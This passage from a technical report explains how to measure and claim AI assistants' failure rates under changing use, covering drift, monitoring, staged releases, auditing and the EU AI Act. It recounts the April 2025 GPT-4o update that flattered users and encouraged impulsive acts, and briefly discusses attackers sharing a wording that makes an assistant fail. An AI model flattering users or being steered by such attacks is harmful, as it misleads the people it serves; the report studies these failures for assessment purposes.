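The recalculation also assumes that the profile doesn't depend on the system, but people change what they ask for as they learn what a system does well. Halving the support assistant's failure rate on technical faults lowers the shop's overall rate from 1.82% to 1.46% only if customers ask the same questions as before. Suppose they notice the improvement and technical faults grow from 9% to 30% of demands, with the other classes shrinking in proportion. The overall rate would then rise to about 2.05%, even though the assistant had not become worse at anything. The shop might still be better off, because the assistant would settle technical questions that used to go to its staff.

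Users' actions can affect the grading too. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a sepsis model that uses those orders as a predictor partly repeats the doctor's judgement. Early treatment prompted by a correct alert may prevent the organ damage that defines sepsis, and the alert would then count as a false alarm.

Some evidence suggests that these effects were small for version 2 of Epic's model. When Wong and colleagues counted only the scores from before a clinician first appeared to suspect sepsis, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. The incidence of sepsis also stayed close to its historical level after the switch to version 2. But all four health systems had already been using alerts from the first version, so these results don't show what would have happened without alerts.

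Attackers adapt the most, because they look for inputs that make the system fail. Suppose one kind of trick works on the shop's assistant in one attempt in 1,000. Someone who tries it 1,000 times independently has a 63% chance of at least one success. If that person posts the successful wording online, demands that use it might grow to 1% of the shop's total and succeed 90% of the time, which would raise the overall failure rate from 1.82% to 2.70%. The shop could not have predicted that share from its old log, because nobody had discovered the wording when the log was recorded. For deliberate attacks, the chance that an attacker succeeds within a stated number of attempts is more informative than the overall failure rate.

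### Rankings that hold while failure rates change

Results in a new setting are often more predictable than these examples suggest. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 image models and compared their accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. After a standard transformation of the scores, the results often lay close to a straight line, so models that did better on familiar data also did better on unfamiliar data. The line explained 99.6% of the variation for 219 models on the original and new ImageNet sets, and 98.4% for 162 models that classified satellite images from later years than their training data.

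The pattern was weaker for photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, where the line explained 88% of the variation among models pretrained on ImageNet and 54% among the others. It did not hold for tissue images from a new hospital or for some kinds of artificial noise. An assessor who has results only from the familiar setting can't tell whether the pattern holds in a new one.

Even a near-perfect line doesn't keep the failure rate constant. These are some of the results from the re-created ImageNet and from a re-created version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs:

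| Model | Failure rate, original set | Failure rate, new set | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on CIFAR-10 | 1.6% | 4.5% | 2.8 times |
| Random features (an older method) on CIFAR-10 | 14.4% | 26.9% | 1.9 times |
| Best on ImageNet | 17.1% | 27.8% | 1.6 times |
| AlexNet on ImageNet | 43.5% | 56.0% | 1.3 times |

Recht and colleagues describe the more accurate models as more robust because they lost fewer points of accuracy. But the failure rates of these models rose by a larger factor than those of the less accurate models. A buyer could still have mostly relied on the old ranking to choose between two models, but if someone had promised a failure rate of 1.6%, the actual rate would have been almost three times as high.

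The researchers offer a simple model of how this can happen. Suppose the difficulty of the inputs follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and each model has a skill s. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the model gets an input of difficulty τ right with probability Φ(s − τ), its overall failure rate is

1 − Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

When the inputs become harder, μ rises by the same amount for every model. Every failure rate goes up, but more skilful models still fail less often, so the ranking stays the same. On ImageNet, the quantity in the outer brackets fell by about 0.36 for the leading model and 0.32 for AlexNet. A fall of 0.35 would raise a failure rate of 1% to 2.4%. The researchers present this as an illustration, not the true explanation.

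Language models can follow a similar pattern. Across the seven models in *RealSWE*, scores on the original and shortened requests correlate at about 0.98. But Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, because several models had started within two points of one another. With so few models, the correlation also depends heavily on the weakest one, which came last on both sets. In ChatBench, GPT-4o stayed ahead of Llama, but its average lead shrank from 25 points when the models worked alone to 9 when people used them, and to 5 when people had first tried the question themselves. With a lead that small, a buyer might reasonably prefer the cheaper model, even though the ranking hadn't changed.

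Epic's sepsis model shows the same problem with the AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. Epic's own validation of version 2 found values of 0.83 to 0.86, and the four outside health systems found 0.82 to 0.92, so the developer's figure held up. But the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37, and the share of patients without sepsis who had a false alarm ranged from 4% to 17%. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss far more cases, or raise far more false alarms, than it expected.

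An assessor who has both test results and results from use for many earlier systems can fit a line relating the two and forecast the next system's failure rate in use. Few assessors have that much data, and a line through only three earlier models, as in OpenAI's study, can be far off. When a system enters a new setting, the assessor has no such line and needs to grade a sample of the system's outputs there.

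## Detecting changes in use after release and deciding when to retest

A system's failure rate can change even if the system never moves to a new customer. Drift is a change over time in the operational profile, or in how often the system fails within a demand class. Either kind of drift can make the failure rate measured at release inaccurate within months.

### Where drift comes from

New users often want different things than early users do. In the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reports that personal matters made up 44% of conversations among the newest Claude users, compared with 38% among people who had signed up a year earlier. The arrival of many new users can therefore change the operational profile even if no existing user changes their behavior.

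New features attract new requests. After ChatGPT Images 2.0 launched in April 2026, OpenAI saw multimedia requests grow to 7.8% of messages. Features can also move requests between products. Much of the programming in the Claude app moved to Claude Code, a coding agent whose traffic appears in Anthropic's API records. The agent splits a job into many small API calls, and Anthropic's classifier labels each as a separate task, so part of the change in the API's profile comes from a change in what counts as one demand.

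Seasons, events and the time of day cause temporary changes in use. Anthropic (2026) found that questions about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Requests for recipes are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as over the whole day.

Users also learn what a system can do and how to ask for it. People who had used Claude for at least six months had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points among users with the same kind of task, and 4 points after Anthropic also controlled for the model, the country and the type of use. Practice may explain this, but people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude, and Claude judged which conversations were successful. If practice helps, an influx of beginners could raise the failure rate within every class.

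Finally, the developer may change the model, its instructions or the servers that run it, which can raise the failure rate even if the inputs stay the same.

### How fast use changes

Successive usage studies show how much the mix of requests can change. The ChatGPT figures below come from OpenAI's usage study, as quoted by Social Media Today, and the Claude figures come from the March edition of Anthropic's study.

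| Product | Type of use | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, July 2024 to July 2025 | Writing | 36% | 24% |
| | Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| | Practical guidance | about 29% | about 29% |
| Claude app, November 2025 to February 2026 | Coursework | 19% | 12% |
| | Personal use | 35% | 42% |
| | Ten most common tasks | 24% | 19% |

By the earlier measure D, ChatGPT's profile changed by at least 12% in a year, and the Claude app's split between work, personal use and coursework changed by about 7% in three months. The pace is uneven. Anthropic reports that the share of the ten most common tasks rose only from 23% to 24% between August and November 2025.

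Some of these changes were temporary. Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to school holidays. Each of these editions of its index sampled about a week, so comparing two of them can't distinguish a trend from the effect of a holiday. For the June edition, Anthropic sampled conversations every day and found that personal use rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. That rise is about twice the change between November and February. An assessor should therefore compare whole weeks, and a business with busy seasons should also compare the same weeks in different years.

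Published shares can also change because researchers change how they count. The March edition puts computer and mathematical tasks at 35% of conversations in the Claude app, compared with 36% the previous August, but also reports that their share fell by 18% over that period. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the method changed. An assessor who replaces the classifier should re-sort the old log with the new classifier before comparing it with the current log.

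Failure rates can also change during a single release. Williams and colleagues compared how much weekly misbehaviour rates varied within the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with how much they changed from each release to the next. The median variation across behaviours was greater within a release than between adjacent releases. Above the 75th percentile, variation was greater between releases, so the largest changes came with new models.

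This comparison doesn't show that users caused the variation within a release, because OpenAI also updated the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation) and made other adjustments during the same weeks. Chance may also explain much of the variation. The GPT-5 sample had about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, and unsafe answers about self-harm occurred in 5.6 of every 100,000 replies. If the weekly rates came from that sample, it contained fewer than one such answer per week on average.

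The team checked its forecasts against GPT-5.4's production rates from two weeks in March 2026, starting a week after release. These data are good evidence about that period, but they can't show whether the rates were the same in May.

### A monitoring routine

An assessor can watch for drift by repeating five steps, for example every week:

1. Sort a random sample of demands into the demand classes, with the classifier that produced the original profile.
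2. Compare the shares with the profile behind the stated failure rate. Comparing them only with last week's would miss a slow change.
3. Recalculate the overall failure rate from the new shares and the tested class rates.
4. Grade a random sample of outputs under the rules used in the tests, and compare the results class by class.
5. Retest if any result crosses a limit set in advance.

Recalculating takes little work and gives a precise result. If the shop's class failure rates are known, 1,000 correctly sorted demands give the overall rate with a standard error of about 0.09 percentage points. But the calculation assumes that the class rates haven't changed, and the only way to check that is by grading.

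Grading costs more and gives a noisier result. Suppose the shop grades 1,000 outputs a week and raises an alarm at 26 or more failures. At its normal failure rate of 1.82%, it would have a false alarm in about 5% of weeks, or two or three times a year. If the true rate rose to 2.81%, the alarm would go off in about two-thirds of weeks.

### A shift that the usual index misses

Many companies summarise changes in class shares with the population stability index (PSI), which comes from banking, where analysts use it to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people behind a credit-scoring model. If pᵢ is the old share of class i and pᵢ′ the new one, the index is

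PSI = Σ (pᵢ′ − pᵢ) ln(pᵢ′ / pᵢ)

The population stability index is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. By convention, analysts treat a value below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large change.

Suppose the shop starts selling more complicated products, and its customers ask more questions about faults and injuries:

| Demand class | Tested share | New share | Contribution to the index | Change in the overall failure rate |
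|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account questions | 60% | 50% | 0.018 | −0.05 points |
| Refund requests | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Technical faults | 9% | 17% | 0.051 | +0.64 points |
| Injury questions | 1% | 3% | 0.022 | +0.40 points |
| Total | | | 0.091 | +0.99 points |

The index is 0.091, too low to set off the alarm, but the failure rate has risen by more than half, from 1.82% to 2.81%. Conversely, if 15% of all demands changed from account questions to refund requests, the index would be 0.104 and set off the alarm, although the failure rate would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points.

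The index goes wrong because it ignores how often the system fails in each class. An alarm should weight each change in share by the class's failure rate, using the sum in the last column, Σ (pᵢ′ − pᵢ)qᵢ. If some failures do more harm than others, the assessor can multiply each qᵢ by a measure of the harm a failure causes in that class.

A class with few tests needs a cautious value for qᵢ, such as the upper confidence bound, because with a measured rate of zero, growth in that class could not raise the estimated failure rate. A claim based on tests without failures needs the same caution. In the earlier example, 3,000 tests without a leaked order gave the shop a 95% bound of 0.10%. With the new shares, the bound is 0.30%, because only 30 of those tests were injury questions, which now make up 3% of use.

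The index also depends on the number of classes. With a sample of 1,000 demands, chance alone gives an average index of about 0.003 for four classes and about 0.1 for 100 equally common classes. If a class is empty in one of the two periods, the index is infinite.

### Classifiers and estimates without grading

The classifier test described earlier for telling test prompts from real ones can also compare this month's inputs with those from the month of the tests. It can detect changes within a class that the class shares don't show, such as questions about a new product.

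But a classifier's accuracy is a poor measure of how much a change matters. At the shop, D is only 10%, so a classifier given only the four classes could be right at most 55% of the time, even though failures have increased by half. A classifier given the full text might easily separate December from June by the Christmas greetings, even if they don't affect failures. The assessor should therefore read the inputs that the classifier rates as most typical of the new month, and grade the system's answers to them.

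Other methods try to estimate accuracy without grading any new answers, and a common one uses the model's confidence. The assessor sets a confidence threshold so that the share of graded test answers scoring below it equals the failure rate on those tests. At the shop, the threshold might be 0.6, with 1.82% of test answers scoring below it. If 2.8% of next month's answers score below 0.6, the estimated failure rate for that month is 2.8%.

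This works only if confidence has the same relation to correctness in both months. If the shop cut its return period from 30 days to 14 and nobody updated the assistant, the assistant would keep giving the old answer with the same confidence, and the estimate would stay the same even though every answer about the return period was wrong. Chat assistants also need a substitute for the confidence score, such as the semantic entropy described earlier. These estimates are more useful for choosing which outputs to grade first than for replacing grading.

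### When to retest

Each monitoring result calls for a different response:

| What the assessor finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| The recalculated failure rate passes the agreed limit, but class rates are steady | State the new rate, and add tests in the classes that grew |
| A class has outgrown its share of the tests | Add tests in that class, even if none has failed |
| Graded failures rise within a class | Retest that class with recent inputs, and look for the cause |
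| More demands fit none of the classes | Define new classes and test them |
| The developer changes the model, instructions, tools or servers | Retest every class before the change reaches all users |

A change to the system needs the widest retest because it can affect classes that the developer didn't intend to change. Input monitoring can't detect these effects, since users may be sending the same inputs as before. Model developers have published accounts of several such cases.

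### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it had recognised the problem and changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

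The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

Most of the tests before release gave good results, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the model because users had responded well.

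The A/B test is the most instructive part because it used demands from real users. It failed because its grading relied on users' approval. People often approve of flattery, so a sycophantic answer can count as a success.

People's use of the system had changed as well as the system itself. OpenAI says that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier. The effects of the two changes on the overall failure rate multiply. If, to use invented figures, requests for such advice had grown from 2% to 6% of use and the update had raised the failure rate on them from 1% to 5%, their contribution to the overall failure rate would have risen 15-fold, from 0.02 to 0.30 percentage points.

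### Degraded answers from Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three faults in the company's infrastructure, rather than the inputs, made Claude's answers worse at various times in August and September 2025. From 5 August, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs. From 25 August, a wrong setting put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. A change to the code that selects each word triggered a compiler fault that sometimes discarded the most probable word.

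The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic over its servers then increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Once that happened, their next messages were likely to go there too, so an average over all requests understated how badly some users were affected.

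Anthropic had checked changes with benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and "canary" groups, which receive a change before everyone else. Its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Users' complaints were confusing because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms.

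A random sample of graded outputs might have missed the early stage as well. Suppose a service normally fails on 1.82% of requests, but fails on half of those that are misrouted. With 0.8% misrouted, the overall failure rate rises to 2.2%, a change smaller than the standard error from 1,000 graded outputs. With 16% misrouted, the rate is 9.5%, which the same sample would easily detect. Grading a fixed number of outputs from each type of server would have been a better way to find the fault early. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

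Another series of problems followed in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the product around the model. First, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. The second change was meant to let users resume idle sessions faster, but a bug in it repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning. The third was an instruction to write more briefly, which passed several weeks of internal testing. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in one evaluation when the instruction was present.

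The deletion fault affected only sessions that a user had left idle for more than an hour. A test set in which every task starts afresh and runs without a break contains no such sessions, however well its topics match real use. Anthropic's staff also missed the fault at first, partly because two unrelated experiments masked it.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users and extends it to more only if the results are good. The early users test the system with real demands in the real environment, and a serious fault harms fewer people. But OpenAI's A/B test and Anthropic's canary groups were both small trials of this kind, and neither prevented the problem.

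Early users should be chosen at random, and each stage should last at least a full week, so that early use represents later use. Volunteers may use the product differently from other users, which limits what OpenAI can learn from the opt-in trial phase it proposed after the GPT-4o update. The developer also needs to grade outputs instead of relying on approval ratings. After the 2026 problems, Anthropic promised longer trial periods and gradual releases for any change that might make the model less capable.

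A developer must also decide how far to extend the release after a stage without serious failures. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, address this question for self-driving vehicles by calculating the probability of completing a limited amount of further operation without an accident. They don't try to prove that the accident rate is extremely low, which would take an impractical amount of driving.

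The assessor starts with a probability P that the system has no fault capable of causing an accident. If it does have one, let q be the chance of an accident per demand. After T demands without an accident, the probability of kT more without one is

R = [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T + kT)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T]

Nobody knows q, so the method uses the value that makes R lowest. A very large q would probably have caused an accident already, and a very small one would be unlikely to cause one in the next kT demands, so the worst value lies in between. If P is 0.9 and k is 5, the lowest R is 0.94.

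The next table shows how much further operation the method supports at about 95% confidence. The last column applies the method to a shop assistant that has completed 20,000 conversations without leaking another customer's order.

| Initial probability of no such fault | Further operation, as a multiple of past operation | Further conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 5 | 100,000 |
| 0.82 | 1 | 20,000 |
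| 0.72 | 0.5 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 4,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 800 |

The answer depends heavily on the initial probability, which has to come from evidence about the design and its checks. Bishop and colleagues think a simple safety monitor, such as one that brakes for a fixed obstacle, could plausibly have no faults, but that a complex control system that relies on machine learning generally could not. The same doubt applies to a language model. The shop could more plausibly claim zero faults for a small program that blocks any order number not belonging to the customer. For more complex systems, the researchers replace "no fault" with an accident rate so low that it would hardly matter over the period in question.

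Growth in use shortens the time that this confidence covers. With k = 5 and a constant number of vehicles, two months of safe operation support the next ten months. If vehicles join the fleet at a constant rate, a year of safe operation supports only about the next year and a half, because each later year contains more driving. The effect is larger for an online service, whose users can multiply overnight. A month of safe operation at 1% of full traffic supports 15 days at 10%, or a day and a half at 100%.

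A single accident cancels the confidence the method has built up, so it suits rare, serious failures and not the shop's ordinary 1.82% failure rate. The method also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Bishop and colleagues say that, for vehicles sold to the public and updated often, this assumption might hold only for short periods between updates. Evidence from an older version can still count if the developer shows that the new one is at least as safe. The GPT-4o update shows how hard that can be, since each of its changes had looked like an improvement.

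A change in use weakens the evidence even if the system stays the same. Suppose leaks can occur only when customers ask about technical faults. The 20,000 past conversations included 1,800 about faults. With k = 5, these support another 9,000 conversations about faults. The shop would reach that number after 100,000 conversations of all kinds at the old share of 9%, but after only about 53,000 at the new share of 17%.

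## Stating a failure-rate claim and judging someone else's

A failure rate applies to one version of a system, one pattern of use and a limited period, so a supplier who publishes only the number leaves out most of what a buyer needs. Zhao proposes that suppliers publish "versioned operational claims", which state whose requirements they cover, under which conditions and with what uncertainty. He presents this as a research agenda, and the figures in his example are invented. Published studies support some parts of the procedure, but nobody has validated all of it.

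### What a claim must state

A supplier who follows the proposal would state seven things:

1. The version of the system and its settings. For a language model these include the instructions, the documents it can retrieve, the filters, and the way servers route requests.
2. The users and conditions that the claim covers, and any important ones that it leaves out.
3. The operational profile, with its date and source.
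4. How the assessor drew the tests, and any weights that correct for the way they were drawn.
5. What counts as one demand and as a failure, and who or what did the grading.
6. The number of tests and failures, the estimated failure rate and its confidence bound.
7. The date on which the claim expires, and the events that would end it sooner.

Zhao would give the grading rules and the grader their own version numbers. That way, if the measured failure rate falls after a supplier changes the grading model, readers can see that the assistant itself may not have improved.

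The supplier also has to compare the upper bound, rather than the estimated rate, with the limit. For Zhao's billing assistant, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious failures must be below 2.5%. The estimated rate is 1.8%, but the bound is 2.9%, so the evidence doesn't support accepting the assistant, although its true rate may be below the limit. Twelve failures in 667 independent conversations would give about these figures. With 27 failures in 1,500 conversations, the estimate would be the same and the bound would fall just below 2.5%. The supplier should fix the number of tests in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the bound drops below the limit will sometimes pass a bad system by luck.

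### A weak claim and an adequate one

Suppose the supplier of the support assistant advertises: "Our assistant answers 98% of customer questions correctly." An adequate claim for the online shop, with invented details, could read:

> Version 3.2 of the assistant fails in an estimated 1.8% of conversations with the shop's customers, with a 95% upper confidence bound of 2.4%. Version 3.2 means the model, instructions, help articles, filters and server settings that we froze on 1 June 2026. The claim covers customers who write in English on the shop's website. It excludes business accounts, messages with attachments and deliberate attacks. We drew 2,000 conversations at random from those version 3.2 had with these customers between 1 and 28 June, with no customer appearing twice. Account questions made up 60%, refund requests 30%, technical faults 9% and injury questions 1%. A conversation fails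 if the assistant gives materially wrong advice, reveals another customer's data, wrongly reports that it has solved the problem, or doesn't answer a question it is meant to handle. Two trained staff graded each conversation under version 4 of our rules, and a third settled disagreements. They found 36 failures. The claim expires on 31 October 2026, before the Christmas season. It expires sooner if we change anything in version 3.2, if the shop changes its return policy, or if a change in the mix of question types raises the recalculated failure rate above 2.5%.

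The advertised 98% could be accurate and still mislead a buyer. It is about right for the shop, but the equipment maker would get 92.9%. It could come from 100 tests with two failures, which put the upper bound on the failure rate at 6.2%, or from 2,000 tests with 40 failures, which put it at 2.6%. If the assistant passes a tenth of questions to staff and the supplier counts only the rest, the assistant correctly answers 88% of all questions. And if customers ask ten questions in each conversation, as many as 20% of conversations could contain a wrong answer.

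Even the longer claim covers only the overall failure rate. The sample has about 20 injury questions, and if four of them failed, the upper bound on their failure rate would be 40%. A shop that worries mainly about injuries needs a separate claim based on many more injury questions.

### An auditor's questions

An auditor can save time by first asking the questions whose answers could end the review early. Stopping there means the claim does not yet have adequate support. The system may still be good, and the supplier can return with better evidence.

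| Question | Answer that should stop the review |
|---|---|
| 1. Which version did you test, and is it the one on sale? | "We have updated it since, but the new one is better." |
| 2. What is one demand, and what counts as a failure? | "The graders used their own judgement." |
| 3. Whose use does the rate describe, and how do you know the class shares? | "We used a standard benchmark." |
| 4. Could every kind of demand in the claim have entered the tests? | "We left out the ones that were hard to grade." |
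| 5. Who graded the outputs, and how often are they wrong? | "Another model did, and nobody has checked it." |
| 6. How many independent tests did you run, and how many failed? | "We only have the percentage." |
| 7. Does the confidence bound meet a limit that you set before testing? | "The estimate does." |
| 8. What has changed since the tests? | "We don't monitor that." |

Some of these problems are easy to fix. For example, a supplier who left hard-to-grade demands out of the test can tell buyers in the claim that it doesn't cover them.

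The word "independent" in the sixth question can decide the outcome. Kaur recommends that developers report how far related tests tend to pass or fail together. If n tests come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, they carry roughly as much information as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent tests. Suppose the shop's 2,000 conversations had come from only 200 customers, with ten each, and ρ was 0.1. They would be worth about 1,050 independent conversations, and the upper bound would rise from 2.4% to roughly 2.6%, above Zhao's limit.

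When testers report no failures, it matters whether they would have found one if the system were prone to it. Kaur compares two attacks on a model, using invented success rates. Both attacks succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model, but against an acceptable model the first succeeds 10% of the time and the second 85%. The odds that the model is unsafe therefore fall by a factor of nine if the first attack fails, but by a factor of only 1.5 if the second does. A developer can measure an attack's success rate against an unsafe model by trying it on a model known to have the fault. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result.

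The number of clean tests an auditor should demand also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially thinks harm rates of 0.5% and 1% are equally likely. The regulator would need 915 independent tests without a failure to favour the lower rate strongly enough to approve release. If both rates were a hundred times lower, the regulator would need 92,097. These figures apply only if the tests match real use, which running more tests cannot establish.

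### Doubt about the assumptions

A confidence bound accounts for the limited number of tests, but not for the chance that the assessor's assumptions are wrong. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) point out that doubt about the assumptions lowers confidence in the claim. Suppose tests with no failures support a failure rate below one in 1,000 at 99% confidence. If an auditor is only 90% sure that the grader was accurate and the tests matched real use, and has no other evidence, confidence in the claim could be as low as about 89%.

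Engineers often allow for such doubt by collecting evidence for a strong claim and then relying on a weaker one. An expert who is 99% confident that a failure rate is below one in 100,000 might treat a rate below one in 1,000 as certain. But there is still a 1% chance that the expert is wrong, and the failure rate could then be any higher number. If the system would fail every time in that case, the chance of a failure on the next demand is about 1%, ten times the supposedly cautious one in 1,000. The researchers call this kind of reasoning "very unforgiving" until long experience without failures supplements the expert's opinion.

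Lowering the reliability a system must achieve is sometimes more practical than collecting more evidence. Sizewell B's protection software was first required to fail on no more than one in 10,000 demands, and experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down. The regulator accepted the software on that basis, and the statistical tests came later. The shop could similarly add a small program that blocks other customers' order numbers, so that preventing leaks would no longer depend on the assistant alone.

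### What system cards support

Developers' system cards seldom contain enough detail for an auditor to calculate a bound on the failure rate. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of failures and tests for a harm rate. None of the disclosures described how much the results depended on one another.

Even exact counts can leave the failure rate unclear. Kaur takes an example from the card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. The model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts, so the 95% interval for the failure rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. Users would want to know the failure rate per response, which could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2% if one bad response was enough to count a prompt as a failure.

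OpenAI's 2026 cards include results closer to real use. The GPT-5.6 forecasts described earlier are failure rates under a known profile, because they come from real conversations in their natural proportions. But they cover only single replies to the previous model's users.

In the GPT-6 Astra card's simulated coding tasks, 34 of 54,218 runs were flagged, a rate of 0.063%. If the runs are independent, the 95% upper bound is about 0.08%. The tasks came from inside OpenAI, so a company with different code and permissions could not adopt the rate as its own.

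Results on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts can't support a claim about how often a model fails in real use, because OpenAI selected prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved.

### Judging a claim without the logs

Model developers hold the logs that an outside auditor would need to check a profile. Outsiders can use public datasets of conversations such as WildChat instead, but forecasts from these are too imprecise to distinguish a rate of 1.8% from one of 2.9%.

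A developer could publish much of the missing information without releasing a single conversation:

- the share of each demand class, with the dates of the log and the groups of users it leaves out
- the number of tests and failures in each class
- the grading rules, and how often the automatic grader disagreed with people
- a few invented examples of each class, which staff have compared with real ones

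With these figures, the equipment maker could calculate its own 7.1% instead of relying on the shop's 1.82%. It could also see how few injury questions the supplier had tested. If a class is so small that its size might identify someone, the developer can publish an upper limit on its share. Merging it into a larger class would protect users equally well but hide the rare requests that matter most.

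Published totals don't prove that the developer counted correctly. To check, an auditor could draw and grade a sample inside the developer's systems and take away only the counts.

Amendments to the EU's AI Act, published on EUR-Lex, have given European regulators stronger rights of access. The European Commission's AI Office can order companies to provide access to their AI systems, explain them and keep data. It can also inspect companies' premises and appoint independent auditors. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the systems covered include those whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A shop's AI assistant built on another company's model would usually fall outside this category. Even where the AI Office has access, it may use what it collects only to enforce the Act, so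 buyers would not see the logs.

### What the EU AI Act asks about representative tests

The Act's strictest requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk. They start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, education and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A shop's support assistant would probably not be high-risk.

The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 10* contains the requirement closest to an operational profile. Test data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties, including for the groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and reflect the place and setting of use. But Article 10 sets no measure of representativeness and does not require providers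 to establish how often each kind of input occurs. A provider's test data might therefore represent the right groups of people without matching the mix of requests the system receives in use.

Other articles cover further parts of a claim:

| Provision | What the provider must do | What a failure-rate claim would add |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance | A confidence bound to compare with the threshold |
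| Article 13 | State the tested and expected accuracy, and known circumstances that may affect it | The profile behind the expected accuracy |
| Article 15 | Declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use | The number of tests, and how the assessor drew them |
| Article 72 | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime | Separate tracking of class shares and class failure rates |

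Article 13, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, is the most useful to a buyer because it separates the accuracy measured in tests from the accuracy the buyer should expect. The Commission's guidance and template for monitoring plans, due by 2 September 2027, may clarify how much providers will have to measure under Article 72.

Under the transitional rules, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start becomes subject to them only if its design changes significantly, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company's older system could therefore gain very different users and fail much more often without becoming subject to the duties.

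### Why an operational design domain is not a profile

Developers of automated vehicles describe a vehicle's intended use with an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it may drive. The domain might include city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day or night, in dry weather or rain, but it doesn't specify how often each condition occurs. Zhao therefore asks for the domain plus the probabilities of routes, weather, traffic and other drivers' behaviour within it.

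Suppose two fleets run identical taxis in the same domain, and the taxis fail on one trip in 100,000 in dry weather and one in 10,000 in rain. If the first fleet makes 5% of its trips in rain and the second makes 40%, they have 1.45 and 4.6 failures per 100,000 trips, respectively. The second fleet's failure rate is more than three times the first's, even though both stay within their permitted conditions on every trip.
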